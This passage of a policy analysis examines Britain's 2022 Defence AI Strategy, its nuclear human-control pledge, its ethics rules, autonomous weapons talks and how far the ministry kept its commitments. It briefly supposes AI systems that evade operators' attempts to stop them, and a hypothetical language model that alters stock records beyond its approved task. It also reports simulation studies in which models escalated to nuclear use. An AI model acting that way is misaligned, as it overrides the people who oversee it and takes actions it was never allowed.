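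The ministry did not say which existential risks it had in mind. In the next paragraph it warned that disinformation and deepfakes could, in extreme circumstances, "overwhelm and paralyse critical national decision-making", and that shortages of computer chips could become strategically important, but neither would end humanity. A little later it discussed new weapons of mass destruction and the use of AI in nuclear forces, either of which conceivably could. The best reading of the text is therefore that AI might lead to extinction through a war between states.

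The strategy does not discuss loss of control in the sense of an AI system resisting human control. The closest it comes is a remark that the spread of autonomous machines could mean "reduced human involvement in (or even control over) operations". In that passage people lose control because they have stepped back and events move quickly, and they could presumably regain it by switching the machines off. The drafters had probably heard the argument about resistant systems from Whittlestone and colleagues, but an official who read only the strategy would not have come across it.

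The ministry planned to study AI's strategic effects by supporting two central bodies, the National Science and Technology Council (a committee of ministers) and the Office for Science and Technology Strategy. It would give them intelligence and military expertise, for example through "wargaming, red-teaming and scenario-based investigations", and would encourage research with allies and universities. These are sensible methods for a danger with no past cases to study. In a scenario exercise, organisers might tell officials that a foreign company has lost control of a model running partly on rented computers in Britain, and give them an afternoon to work out who could legally cut the power. The exercise would cost little and quickly show whether anyone had that authority.

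However, the ministry gave itself only a supporting role, and the government had created the two central bodies mainly to pursue scientific advantage. The chapter names no official responsible for extreme risks and sets no budget or deadline for studying them. For the strategy as a whole, the ministry's second most senior civil servant and the deputy head of the armed forces would oversee the work, each major part of the organisation had six months to respond, and a board would review progress every year and update the strategy after two. But the ministry did not include extreme risk among its four immediate priorities, which were to organise its data, open the Defence AI Centre, put its ethical policy into practice and draw up technology plans.

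### "Not itself a threat"

Later in the same chapter, in a passage on deterrence, the ministry wrote that "as an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat". This seems to contradict the sentence on existential risk, but whether it does depends on where the risk comes from.

The two statements are easy to reconcile if the ministry was thinking of war between states. In the threat-based approach to strategy, a threat has to come from an adversary with the intention and the means to do harm. Under that definition, an official could deny that AI is a threat and still fear that governments would blunder into nuclear war by using it.

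The statements are much harder to reconcile if existential risk includes loss of control. The ministry called AI harmless in itself because it saw AI as an enabling technology, meaning one that helps people do what they already want to do. That description fits a targeting program, but not a system that pursues an aim its operators never intended and gets round their attempts to stop it. Such a system would have the means to do harm and something that works like an intention. Nine months earlier, the civil departments had accepted in their passage on AGI that unsafe future AI could itself be a source of danger.

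The ministry was not consistent in this claim. Earlier in the chapter it wrote that some military systems "will simply malfunction", which would be a harm caused by the system without any misuse. The sentence on threats may have been just a loose way of reassuring readers that the ministry would keep using AI.

All the same, it introduces a paragraph whose remedies mostly concern adversaries. If an enemy attacked Britain with AI, the ministry would consider both how the enemy had used it and the harm done when deciding how to respond. It would also make sure that irresponsible use was "discovered, attributed, and met with an appropriate response". If a British company lost control of its own model, attribution, or finding out who was responsible, would be easy but would not stop the model.

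### From a fast machine to a wider war

The ministry argued that conflicts could escalate as more units with AI, which act faster than older forces, entered the area. The other side might be unable to tell which units used AI. Some of those units could then behave unexpectedly because their owner intended it, because several systems interacted in a way nobody foresaw, because an enemy hacked or deceived them, or because they broke. Commanders on the other side would see the behaviour without knowing the reason. They would have little time to find out, and they might have handed part of their own response to machines.

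An uncrewed patrol boat might turn sharply towards a foreign frigate because someone has interfered with the boat's satellite navigation. If the boat had a crew, the frigate's captain could treat the turn as a signal, since a sailor would have chosen to make it. Here nobody chose it, but the captain doesn't know that and may have a minute to decide whether to fire. This is why the ministry thought it might be crucial in a crisis to know whether a system used AI and how much. That knowledge would help less than the ministry implied, because a government that had ordered the turn could blame the software afterwards. The ministry itself warned of attempts to "obscure responsibility for illegal or malign use".

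The last step in the ministry's argument, that having fewer people involved could "alter conflict thresholds", is the least certain, because the thresholds might move in either direction. Governments may take more risks with uncrewed machines and be quicker to shoot at them, but they may also feel less need to retaliate when they lose one. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

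The ministry hoped to learn from industries such as finance, which have found ways to limit sudden shocks in fast and competitive markets. It presumably had circuit breakers in mind. For most of the trading day, for example, American exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7%, which gives people time to work out whether automated traders are responding to news or only to each other. An exchange can force traders to stop, but nobody can order two hostile navies to pause, so they would have to agree on a pause in advance and trust each other to keep to it.

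The ministry also made the opposite argument, in a single sentence, that AI might improve stability by allowing "more complex modelling" and "better-informed decision-making", and so reduce the risk of miscalculation. This argument is largely about software that helps leaders and their staff to think, rather than the sensors and weapons that raise fears of escalation because they react in seconds. A country could have both kinds of system, and good advice might still arrive too late to prevent the first shots.

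### What the simulations found

In recent experiments, researchers mostly put a large language model in the position of a national leader, or ask it to recommend what a country should do, and record its choices. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models took turns running eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases nuclear, and none de-escalated over a simulation.

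For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), who had assessed Britain's military AI plans in 2022, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises, totalling 329 turns, between the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, the two sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and then privately chose an action from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

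Every game included nuclear threats or posturing by at least one side. Claude went past the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline meant that a losing model would be defeated for good on a known turn, but it did not force the model to answer in seconds. The result therefore seems to support the ministry's concern about shrinking decision times only indirectly. The model was closer to a leader who expects to lose a war by Friday than to a captain with one minute to identify a boat. Payne acknowledged that the deadlines also came with particular scenarios,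 so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

Payne's simulated accidents are closer to the ministry's argument. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that player, so the opponent saw an attack with no sign that it was a mistake. Two such accidents turned a GPT-5.2 move into all-out nuclear war. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, so the accidents were disastrous largely because the intended moves were already close to all-out war.

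In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put simpler questions to more models. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose to use them in fewer than 2% of answers.

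The models' inconsistency is a bigger problem for the ministry's hopes. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A prime minister's staff who asked twice might receive two very different recommendations. Models also picked nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues noted that some of this variation between countries may reflect real differences in their strategies.

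*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same decision in a fictional contest between two countries over a scarce resource, varying only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

These results are a good reason not to let current models recommend action in a nuclear crisis. They are weaker evidence against the ministry's more modest idea of AI that helps people analyse a situation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* suggests that models might summarise documents and predict an adversary's moves, drawing on more information than people can absorb. To test whether this help prevents mistakes, researchers would need to compare leaders who have it with leaders who do not. Jensen and colleagues list research on people working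 with models as future work.

The experiments have other limits. Payne's games always produced a winner, but a real nuclear war might not have one. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested. Above all, none of these studies tests weapons reacting to one another at machine speed, so there is little direct evidence for or against the ministry's main fear about escalation.

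### Rules, exports and the "race to the bottom"

The ministry wrote that there must be no "race to the bottom", meaning the "pursuit of capability without regard for responsibilities and safeguards". Its main remedy was to set an example. Britain would publish its own approach to military AI (the companion statement on ethics), encourage other countries to do the same, and build agreement with allies on following the laws of war. The ministry was open to codes of conduct and to new ways of reporting or verifying what states were doing. It also wanted international bodies to hold violators to account, but did not say how.

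Soon afterwards, the ministry said its "immediate challenge" was to ensure that ethical issues, questions of trust, and its own policies and doctrine did not "impede our legitimate, responsible and ethical development of AI". The adjectives make this aim hard to disagree with, but a rival government trying to judge whether Britain would slow down for safety would probably have concluded that it would not. In its passage on escalation, the ministry also recognised that malfunctions become more likely when countries lower their standards "in the rush to field new battlefield capability", but it did not consider whether its own timetable might add to the rush.

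The ministry wanted to use export controls to keep "military grade" AI away from hostile states and armed groups. It would concentrate on components and hardware that significantly improve performance, with some controls on moving data. Focusing on hardware makes sense because specialised chips that have to cross a border are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy. This works best against large systems that need thousands of such chips. It is less effective against armed groups, which the ministry said it should be particularly concerned about, because they can make a drone recognise a vehicle with free software and an ordinary small processor.

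The ministry also planned to protect British technology from foreign buyers and spies, using its powers over investment, security checks on foreign researchers and export licences. It would identify which components Britain needed to be able to make at home, which it could develop with allies, and which were too common to be worth protecting. This applied the Integrated Review's own-collaborate-access framework to parts of AI, which the government had not done publicly in 2021. The ministry's stated aims included slowing the spread of dangerous technology and protecting Britain's lead.

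Arms control is harder for AI than for missiles. The ministry conceded that "AI power" is difficult to measure and monitor. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but two drones that look identical may carry very different software, and engineers can change it overnight. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues more hopefully that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. It also points out that many AI standards and testing practices are partly public because of the technology's commercial origins, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than secret military programmes.

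The ministry's more practical proposals were for confidence-building, meaning steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidents without giving up any weapons. Britain would share its methods for testing systems and reviewing new weapons, and would help develop codes of conduct. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union provided a precedent by setting rules for their warships when operating close together, including signals to announce their next moves. A version for AI might require an uncrewed boat to broadcast that a computer is steering it.

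The ministry said it was critical to talk to potential adversaries as well as allies. With Russia at war in Ukraine, there was little chance of such talks with Moscow. American and Chinese experts have since taken up a similar problem. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that AI might disrupt the networks through which leaders command nuclear weapons, or start a cyberattack on the other side's forces. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to work out whether the other government was responsible. The experts, whose unofficial dialogue helps to inform official talks, want both governments to prepare for such a case.

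### The nuclear pledge

In the chapter's firmest commitment, the ministry promised to keep Britain's nuclear weapons under "human political control" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It also strongly encouraged other nuclear states to do the same.

The pledge rules out a system that could launch a missile without human authorisation, such as a program that fired automatically on detecting that an enemy had destroyed London. It also appears to rule out leaving the decision to military officers and their software without political authority. The words "regardless of any use" still allow for AI in the nuclear forces, where it could watch for incoming missiles, analyse intelligence, plan targets or manage communications with submarines.

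That leaves a gap. A warning system could wrongly report an attack, a second program could rank the possible responses, and the prime minister could have a few minutes to choose one. A human politician would still be in control, as promised, but nearly everything the prime minister knew would have come from software.

The Integrated Review had already said that only the prime minister could authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that this kept them under political control. In 2022 the ministry added the word "human" and the reference to AI. Six weeks later, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later statements have varied in scope, as the table shows.

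| Date | Who | What people must control | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK Ministry of Defence | "our nuclear weapons" | Final political authority, with nothing about the advice behind it |
| July 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | The information, the decision and the launch |
| November 2024 | The United States and China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision alone |
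| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | The whole network linking leaders, sensors and weapons |

The July 2022 paper partly closes the gap with the word "informing", which requires human involvement in preparing the information that leaders see. The three governments also said they would keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". To keep that commitment, they would have to reject any AI system that sped up their own decision process so much that leaders had no time to think, though they could do little about the time pressure created by an incoming enemy missile.

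Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed the American and Chinese wording on 16 November 2024. It is the narrowest of the four, but it was politically important because China had not joined the 2022 paper.

Britain's position became harder to follow in 2025, when it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that took note of the British and French policy. Mexico had put forward the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demanded human control of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure it. According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted for it, 44 abstained and nine voted against, including Britain, France, the United States, Russia and North Korea. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution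 or abstained.

Three years earlier Britain had asked other nuclear states to make a commitment much like the one it now voted against. Its vote does not necessarily mean it had changed its mind about human control. The General Assembly resolution was not binding, made reporting voluntary and allowed for national security, but it covered entire command systems and called for details that Britain may prefer to keep secret. Some countries more sympathetic to the resolution also had reservations. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland, which voted in favour, said the text should have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt, by contrast, regretted that the sponsors had weakened the text and that the nuclear states had still not supported it.

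Some governments may also see an advantage in keeping the option to automate. Payne describes a 2025 experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them. An enemy may be less willing to attack if it believes that no frightened leader can stop the retaliation. But automation would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

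The next attempt at a common rule failed in May 2026, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met for their review conference. Early drafts of the final document said that people must keep control of nuclear command systems, and the idea had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra's *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (2026). Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was removed. Sethi and Samudra concluded that the nuclear-armed states as a group wanted to keep the question open so they could use it in bargaining. That may be too sweeping, since InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts. The conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

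By late 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, that had said in some form that people would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House noted that governments had disavowed AI that launches weapons by itself fairly easily, but had not formally committed to renouncing it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

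The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states now need to turn the broad principle into working safeguards. One safeguard might be a rule requiring officers to confirm any AI warning of an attack with a second sensor that does not rely on the same software. Britain's 2022 pledge allows such a rule but does not require it.

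## Ambitious, Safe, Responsible: the rules for the military's own AI

The Defence AI Strategy came with a shorter policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, on how the armed forces should develop and use their own AI. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence put ambition first. It wanted its rules to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, and it encouraged teams to explore bold ideas before deciding whether they were acceptable.

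The ministry explained this by comparing AI with electricity. People planning a major piece of equipment start by deciding what it is for, not by asking whether electricity will make it unsafe. Engineers deal with the electrical hazards during design, manufacture and use. The ministry wanted to treat AI the same way because it thought early limits would be arbitrary and soon out of date.

The ministry admitted that the comparison was imperfect. The main difference, which matters for safety, is that engineers often cannot tell from the inside of a neural network how it will behave somewhere new, whereas an electrician can usually work out from a wiring diagram what a circuit will do. The ministry also accepted that some ideas might prove impossible to deliver safely, so the policy does not approve everything in advance. But it postpones the decision until a team has already spent money and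 has reasons to carry on.

### The five principles

An annex to the statement sets out five ethical principles for every use of AI, from payroll to the battlefield. The principles add to existing law.

The first principle is human-centricity. Teams must assess and consider a system's impact on people, "for a full range of effects both positive and negative", throughout the system's life. These people include the targets of military action. If a program recommends which houses soldiers should search for weapons, its designers must consider the families whose homes are searched by mistake as well as the soldiers spared pointless searches.

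The second principle is responsibility. It must be clear who is responsible for an AI system and accountable for what it does, and there must be "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" from its design to its disposal. For example, if an army drone combining one company's aircraft with another's recognition software hit an ambulance, the ministry should already have a record of who was responsible for the training data, who approved the drone for that region and who was in charge of launching it.

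Under the principle of understanding, relevant people must "appropriately" understand AI systems and their outputs, and the means of doing so must be "an explicit part of system design". For example, a sonar operator whose software identifies underwater sounds needs to know that it is unreliable in shallow water and how to recognise when it is failing, but not how engineers trained it.

The fourth principle is bias and harm mitigation. Those responsible for a system must "proactively mitigate the risk of unexpected or unintended biases or harms", whether these arise when it is first used or as it learns, changes or moves to a new setting. For example, a program that watches the gate of a base for suspicious behaviour might work well in one country but, in another, flag everyone in traditional dress.

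The last principle is reliability, which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". A ship's missile defence, for example, has to hit what it aims at, cope with decoys and heavy rain, and keep hackers out. Reliability is the only one of the five principles that a system can plainly fail on a test range, while the others depend heavily on what a team considers appropriate.

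### Who wrote them

The ministry drew up the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on the use of data and AI. According to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the work took 18 months and involved over 100 people and organisations, including critics of defence. In workshops, experts from universities, industry and the military imagined possible futures for military AI and discussed how the government should respond to each. The ministry then tested the draft principles on hypothetical projects.

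CDEI's summary of the fifth principle requires systems to be "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure", but the ministry's official text omits the word "safe". CDEI may have been working from an earlier draft. The omission probably made little practical difference, since the ministry dealt with safety under separate rules, but it shows how far the ministry kept safety apart from its AI principles.

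An ethics advisory panel also helped. Five of its 15 members, including the chair, were UK Ministry of Defence officials or senior military officers. The others included academics, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The panel could only advise. By June 2022 it had met three times, and the ministry stated that the panel had played no part in policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety. Outside challenge would have been most useful on those two subjects.

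### Weapons that choose their targets

The ministry did not rule out AI in weapons. It required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that finds, chooses and attacks its own targets. It said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

The ministry explained that "involvement" could mean a person supervising the weapon in real time, or control "exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". For example, an officer might launch a drone with orders to search a 10-kilometre square for half an hour and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. Nobody would approve the individual strike, but the officer would have chosen the area, the time and the type of target. The ministry could consider that enough involvement in an empty desert but not in a city.

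This flexibility has a reasonable basis, because requiring a human decision for every shot would disable defences against very fast missiles. But the flexibility also makes the promise about "fully autonomous" weapons hard to check. Many people would call the drone in the example fully autonomous because it picks and attacks its own target. The ministry could disagree because a person had set the drone's limits.

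The ministry thought that defining full or partial autonomy would be difficult internationally, so it preferred to build agreement on good practice. Lord Clement-Jones had complained in 2021 about the lack of a definition, and he raised it again in Parliament.

### "Proceed with Caution"

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, at Clement-Jones's suggestion. It heard 35 witnesses, received nearly 70 written submissions, and published its report, "Proceed with Caution", on 1 December 2023. *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which had given evidence, quotes the committee's verdict that the ministry's promise to be ambitious, safe and responsible "has not lived up to reality". The group also observed that the committee's members all came from the core of the political and military establishment, which makes them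 harder to dismiss as opponents of the armed forces.

The committee wanted the government to put its principles into practice and to win public and parliamentary support for what it was doing. The committee's proposed definition classed a weapon as fully autonomous if, once switched on, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". The drone looking for radars would meet that definition.

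The government replied in February 2024. The table lists its answers to the main recommendations, drawn from the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The Bletchley Declaration, in the last row, is the statement governments signed at the AI safety summit in November 2023.

| What the Lords recommended | How the government replied |
|---|---|
| Define fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused |
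| Lead efforts to agree an international instrument swiftly | The laws of war already provide an effective framework |
| Show that legal reviews can handle weapons that keep learning, and say what triggers a new review | A new review "would be appropriate" after a material change, with no threshold given |
| Publish yearly spending on military AI | Too hard to separate from other costs, though the ministry was looking for ways to give a better picture |
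| Seek a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Repeated the pledge of human political control |
| Publish the ethics panel's papers and widen its remit to autonomous weapons | Promised to publish the minutes, and said such weapons were already within the panel's remit |
| Apply the Bletchley Declaration to defence | The ministry's principles were already "well aligned" with it |

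The government openly said that it refused a definition because it feared campaigners would treat any official wording as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It called such a treaty "a threat to UK Defence interests" at a time of war in Ukraine, and expected hostile states to use it to restrain Britain while ignoring it themselves. The government therefore treated even vocabulary as a matter of competition with other states, deciding that a definition was too risky although it accepted that definitions help policymakers.

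The government also had a better argument, which was that the Lords' definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of the controls on it. A ship's gun that could fire automatically would count as fully autonomous even if the captain always kept it on manual. The government could have avoided this problem with a definition based on how a weapon is used, but it did not offer an alternative.

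The reply on legal reviews also left open when a modified weapon needs another review. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to check whether each new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If engineers retrain a targeting program overnight because the enemy has repainted its vehicles, somebody has to decide whether the lawyers must review it again before morning. The phrase "material change" sets no threshold, so they have to use their own judgement.

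The government said the ethics panel's terms of reference covered the "full span" of policy on ethical AI, but the panel had not worked on the autonomous weapons policy when the ministry wrote it in 2022. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reports that critics thought the government had failed to engage with other ethical perspectives and had merely confirmed a course it had already chosen.

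### The talks in Geneva

Britain argues its case on autonomous weapons internationally through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. It has been active in the group of government experts that has discussed these weapons there for years. In March 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft articles on preventing weapons that by their nature cannot comply with the laws of war. That autumn it joined other members in agreeing to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the result would be binding.

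The draft put Britain in a more awkward position. In September 2025, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, declared it ready for formal negotiations. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, pointed out that Britain had not joined them, although it had repeatedly called the convention its preferred forum. Staying silent is a milder step than voting against, but it undercuts one of the government's arguments for caution, that its closest partners share its approach. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

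The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide the next step. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented them from agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the experts have 2027 and 2028 to write an international instrument, and states will then decide whether it is binding. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the deal took hours of overnight talks and fell well short of the ban many states wanted.

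This outcome fits the position the British government set out in 2024. The talks stay in the forum the government prefers, and it has not had to accept a treaty.

### Old safety rules and a new rulebook

The UK Ministry of Defence approached AI safety mainly by applying its existing rules. "Broadly, this is not a new challenge for the Department," it wrote in 2022. The claim has some merit, because the armed forces have long experience with explosives, submarines and fast jets. Where they are exempt from civilian safety law, their policy is to achieve results at least as good as those the law requires, so far as practicable. The Defence Safety Authority writes and enforces regulations, and its investigators study accidents without assigning blame, which encourages people to report mistakes.

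The strategy's rule of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable is also long-standing. In British safety law it means taking a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. When nobody can estimate the risk well, a team under pressure to deliver can easily persuade itself that another six months of trials would be out of proportion.

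The UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into orders in November 2024 with *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook for the whole of defence. This one uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. The government had told the Lords to expect it in early 2024.

Each major part of the ministry now has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement, with evidence, that its AI meets the principles. Teams must assess the ethical risk of each use of AI at the start and again when the project changes. The rating decides who has to approve it:

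- critical or severe risks go to the second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers
- major risks go to a committee for the whole of defence
- moderate and minor risks stay within the part of the organisation that runs the project.

The rating reflects the risk that remains if the safeguards are "working as intended". This is sensible for familiar machines, because ministers do not need to review hazards that engineers have under control. But with a new kind of AI, the main uncertainty may be whether the safeguards work, and a team that overestimates them will send its project to a lower level of scrutiny.

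The rulebook gives a clearer instruction to stop than either the strategy or the 2022 policy statement. Where a system is too complex or unpredictable for anyone to check adequately, "AI must not be adopted". Teams must also halt development or use when severe harm is occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risk.

It is less clear how firmly the rules bind. In a covering note, the ministry described them as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how they would comply. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so the first was due by November 2026. Version 1.1 was still the current text in April 2026, and the ministry does not appear to have published a newer one since.

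A later handbook for industry asks suppliers for "system cards", according to the law firm Burges Salmon. These documents record the risks of a whole system and the setting in which it works, as well as the performance of the model inside it.

### A classifier in the snow

An image classifier shows how the rules are meant to work. Suppose engineers train one on summer drone photographs to pick out armoured vehicles. In trials it finds 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles. The army then sends it to Estonia in January, where snow hides the outlines it relies on. There it finds 70% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of civilian vehicles.

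The effect of these invented figures is larger than it looks, because civilian vehicles are far more common than armoured ones. In an area with 20 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, the program in summer would flag 19 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about a third of its alerts would be wrong. In snow it would flag 14 armoured vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so nearly nine in ten alerts would be wrong, though the program might report the same level of confidence as before.

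The UK Ministry of Defence gave teams several chances to catch this. They must define the conditions for which a system is designed, known as its "operational design domain". Here, that would mean stating that the program was trained only on summer landscapes. The training data should cover the range of real-world conditions. Testers must try realistic awkward cases and demonstrate that the system behaves safely outside its intended conditions, for instance by leaving a snowy picture unlabelled and passing it to an analyst. Once the program is in service, its users must monitor whether conditions still match those it was designed for, so a unit that followed the rules would stop relying on it by the first snowfall.

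The approach is weaker against surprises. Teams must prepare for "reasonably expected" inputs outside the design, and the ministry acknowledged that nobody could list every possible input. A team can easily expect snow in Estonia, but not a combine harvester under camouflage netting. The required monitoring might still reveal the mistake after a few errors.

A general-purpose model poses a different problem, because it has no single task that defines its intended conditions. Suppose the air force buys a language model to answer mechanics' questions about a helicopter. The team limits it to that subject, tests it on 2,000 questions with known answers and approves it. Later, another team connects it to the system for ordering parts. The model turns out to be able to write software, and it alters the stock records to clear a backlog of requests. The tests had not measured its programming ability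 because the requirements did not mention it.

Some of the rules would help. Teams must consider how connected systems might affect one another, analyse security threats and manage risk throughout a system's life, partly because its effects "may not be easily foreseeable". A careful engineer might therefore ask what the model could do with access to the records. But the ministry's tests mainly check whether a system does what its designers and users want. Finding abilities that nobody asked for takes a deliberate search, for example giving the model a practice computer network to see whether it can break in, and the rulebook does not require one.

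On language models specifically, the ministry warned of more familiar problems. Plausible but false answers could mislead people into bad decisions, and the models use a lot of energy. It also left common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot outside the rules where the risk from their output is low. That is sensible for drafting a letter, but the same kind of model may become riskier once it has access to other systems.

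The rule on halting dangerous systems also depends on people being able to halt them. They can halt the classifier and very probably the helicopter assistant, but in a loss of control they might not be able to. In June 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked the ministry for an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence, separate from the ethics panel. The 2024 rulebook creates several new roles for people who check AI, but does not assign extreme risks to any of them.

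## What the Ministry of Defence did with its commitments, 2022–2026

The Defence AI Strategy led to the 2024 rulebook, but it also contained dozens of other promises, few of them with dates. The UK Ministry of Defence set deadlines for secure computing, responses from its own branches and a revision of the whole strategy. Outsiders can learn what happened to the rest only by combining ministers' answers, a parliamentary inquiry and the papers the ministry chose to publish.

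Secrecy complicates this more for some promises than for others. The ministry could have good reasons to keep a war game secret, but a confidence-building measure reassures a rival only if the rival knows about it.

### Ten commitments

The first five commitments in the table concern capability, and the last five concern risk. The two-year refresh concerns both, but it would have let the ministry reconsider dangers that had changed since 2022.

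| Commitment in 2022 | What is publicly known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a Defence AI Centre | At work since April 2022, with little authority over the services | Delivered |
| Write an AI skills framework and appoint a Head of AI Profession | MPs still called the framework "promised" in March 2024; a skills lead started by June 2024 | Partial |
| Write an AI technical strategy | No public version found; a playbook of possible uses came out in February 2024 | Unclear |
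| Set up a joint warfare centre to deal with attacks on and by AI | An Integrated Warfare Centre exists, with no public link to this promise | Unclear |
| Provide cloud computing for Secret data by the end of 2022, and for more sensitive data by the end of 2024 | The ministry missed the first date; no public confirmation of the second | Late |
| Help central government study AI's strategic risks through war games and scenarios | No published study found | No evidence |
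| Develop confidence-building measures, including with potential adversaries | Joint declarations with friendly states; no known measure with Russia or China | Partial |
| Publish as much as possible about safeguards | Rulebook published in November 2024 | Largely delivered |
| Study AI's effects on nuclear, cyber and space stability | A joint nuclear statement in July 2022; no published study found | Partial |
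| Refresh the strategy after two years | Due in June 2024; no revised strategy found | Apparently missed |

The ministry's record is patchy both on its own systems and on dangers that could come from elsewhere. It did best where it had promised to open an office or publish rules for its own systems. It left the least evidence of action on outside dangers, such as a foreign company losing control of a model.

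Some of the partial results count as partial only on a generous reading. The ministry had wanted a Head of AI Profession to own the skills framework, set standards for project teams and create career paths. When an MP asked in April 2024 whether it had appointed one, the minister James Cartlidge replied that the Defence AI Centre was bringing in a "Capability Lead, AI Talent and Skills", as Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2024) records. In an answer that December, also in Parallel Parliament, his successor confirmed that the lead had been in post since June, two years after the strategy. The lead may do much of the same work, but the title suggests a narrower job.

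The missed deadline for the secure cloud held back both the adoption of AI and its assurance. Analysts cannot upload secret satellite photographs to an ordinary commercial service, so without a cloud cleared for secrets the ministry can run large AI models only on its own local machines. Testers also need secret data and plenty of computing power to find out how a model behaves on real material. In 2026 the ministry was still only promising frontier models at every level of secrecy.

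### The Defence AI Centre and the research centre

The Defence AI Centre began work in April 2022. Two months later, the UK Ministry of Defence still listed getting it started as one of its four immediate priorities. The centre is a partnership between the ministry's digital branch, its equipment-buying organisation and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

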